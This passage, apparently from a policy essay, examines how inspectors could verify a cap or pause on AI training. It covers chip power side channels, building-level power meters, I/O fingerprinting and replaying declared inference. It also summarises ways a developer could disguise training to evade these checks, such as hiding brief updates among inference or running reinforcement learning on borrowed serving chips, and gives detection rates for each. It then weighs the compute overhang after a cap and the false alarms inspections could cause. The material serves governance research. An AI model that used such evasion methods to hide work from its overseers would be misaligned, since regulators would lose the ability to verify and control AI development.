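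An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cable. They tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. The hardest to detect hid brief updates to a small set of added parameters among long periods of inference. An improved detector caught it 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to check for the brief drop in power during an update raised that to at least 98%. The models had only 4 to 21 billion parameters, and inspectors would need physical access to the chips.

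A power meter for the whole building would be much less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that two readings a second were enough to detect training. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. About 13% of the simulated runs that used it escaped detection for a full day, but in a separate test on a small model, it took 93% more computation to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding training requires a lot of extra computation. For the hypothetical company, it would turn a six-day run into an 11-day one, a delay that a determined cheat might well accept.

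Small training runs are harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues treated several minor training and fine-tuning jobs, which together drew a tenth of the power, as normal background. The company could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days using a tenth of its chips, and a meter calibrated this way might not raise an alarm.

None of the three studies tested reinforcement learning separately, although developers now use it for much of their training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that this kind of training spends most of its time generating the model's attempts at problems, not updating the parameters. Generating those attempts is inference. *ROSE* (2026) describes how a company can generate them on chips borrowed from serving customers, sometimes in a separate data centre. An inspector who looked only at the borrowed chips could mistake a major training project for ordinary customer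 use.

A company secretly running reinforcement learning could be detected because its model keeps changing. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model serving customers usually stays fixed over many requests, while a model in reinforcement learning may change after every update. At two bytes per parameter, sending a full copy of the hypothetical model means transferring at least 400 gigabytes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, which the operator would later have to match to its declared work. Frequent transfers of this size would be hard to explain as customer service, though a company might avoid them by sending only compressed changes.

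Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), modern software can reproduce a model's output exactly if the inspector knows the relevant settings. A match confirms that the company ran the declared model on the declared question, but does not rule out other work on the same chips. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. Checking a model's whole training history is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method that replays parts of the training from saved copies, but says it still needs research and development.

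Some rules require much less inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors can enforce a limit on how many chips a company owns just by finding and counting them. A freeze on data centres has the same advantage. For a limit on development, inspectors must also distinguish development from other uses of the chips. They might do this by confining some chips to inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that people could probably convert some current inference chips for training.

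Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually build six largely independent ways to check compliance, including staff interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. They expect determined cheats to get around the technical methods until research improves them. Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but a developer could reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP with 100 chips in 29 days. Inspectors could therefore enforce the larger caps much more confidently than this limit.

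Even a perfect training detector could not enforce a ban on automated AI research. Agents that design a better training method and agents that repair software for a bank may run the same model on the same chips. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see the agents' instructions and results, which would expose much more of the company's business than a power meter would.

### Would progress jump when the stop ends?

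A narrow stop may hold back finished models while chips and methods continue to improve. If the government then lifts it all at once, companies could use everything they have accumulated. The next table shows the size of the hypothetical company's first six-month training run after a two-year cap, relative to the effective compute used to train its existing model.

| | Chips stay at 100,000 | Chips double each year |
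|---|---|---|
| Methods stay the same | 6 times | 25 times |
| Methods triple effective compute each year | 57 times | 227 times |

The company might have reached the same level without a stop, but it would have released weaker models on the way, and safety researchers and the public would have had time to find problems in those models. If the cap ended suddenly, the first warning could come from a model far more capable than any that people had studied.

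Supporters of a cap can answer that it would prevent some of this growth. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for large runs, and researchers could not test methods that work only at large scale. But companies would still buy many chips to serve customers, and agents could still work on better methods. A cap on training alone is therefore vulnerable to this objection if it lasts more than a year or so.

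Governments could instead raise the cap in steps. If the company's chips had doubled each year, its first unrestricted run would use about 126 times as much computation as the old cap allowed. Raising the cap tenfold a year would spread that increase over about two years. Freezing chips and restricting research would also make the jump smaller, which is one of the best arguments for combining limits. A freeze on data centres alone would stop only the growth in chips.

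### Would a broad stop block too much?

The combined limit could prevent useful work as well as dangerous work. If fine-tuning the company's model took the usual 1% of its original compute, it would need 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the post-training limit. A thorough attempt to make the model safer might therefore require an exemption. Researchers studying how deception develops during training might also need to train models using more than 10^24 FLOP.

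Some critics would rather pause only when a test shows that a model has dangerous abilities. Safety researchers could then study stronger models before the pause began, and more people would probably support the pause. This argument depends on the test giving enough warning, and it is weaker when a company's model can quickly help build a better model.

A broad stop would still leave safety researchers plenty to study. A developer could examine the internal workings of its existing model, test it for dangerous behaviour and improve the software that monitors it, mostly by running the model. But some of the experiments it could not run might matter a great deal. The exemptions in MIRI's draft could help only if someone reviewed each request quickly.

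The inspections could disrupt ordinary uses too. Rahman and Tajdari's detector misclassified about 3% of other work as training in their main test without disguises. At that rate, 100,000 chips doing only inference could set off around 3,000 false alarms at any moment. Regulators could reduce this by comparing readings across chips or adjusting the detector, though a less sensitive detector would miss more real training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a scientific program or a regular stream of customer requests can have the same rhythm as a training run. A hospital or weather service that shared the data centre would need a way to show what it was doing before an inspector ordered the operator to switch off the chips.
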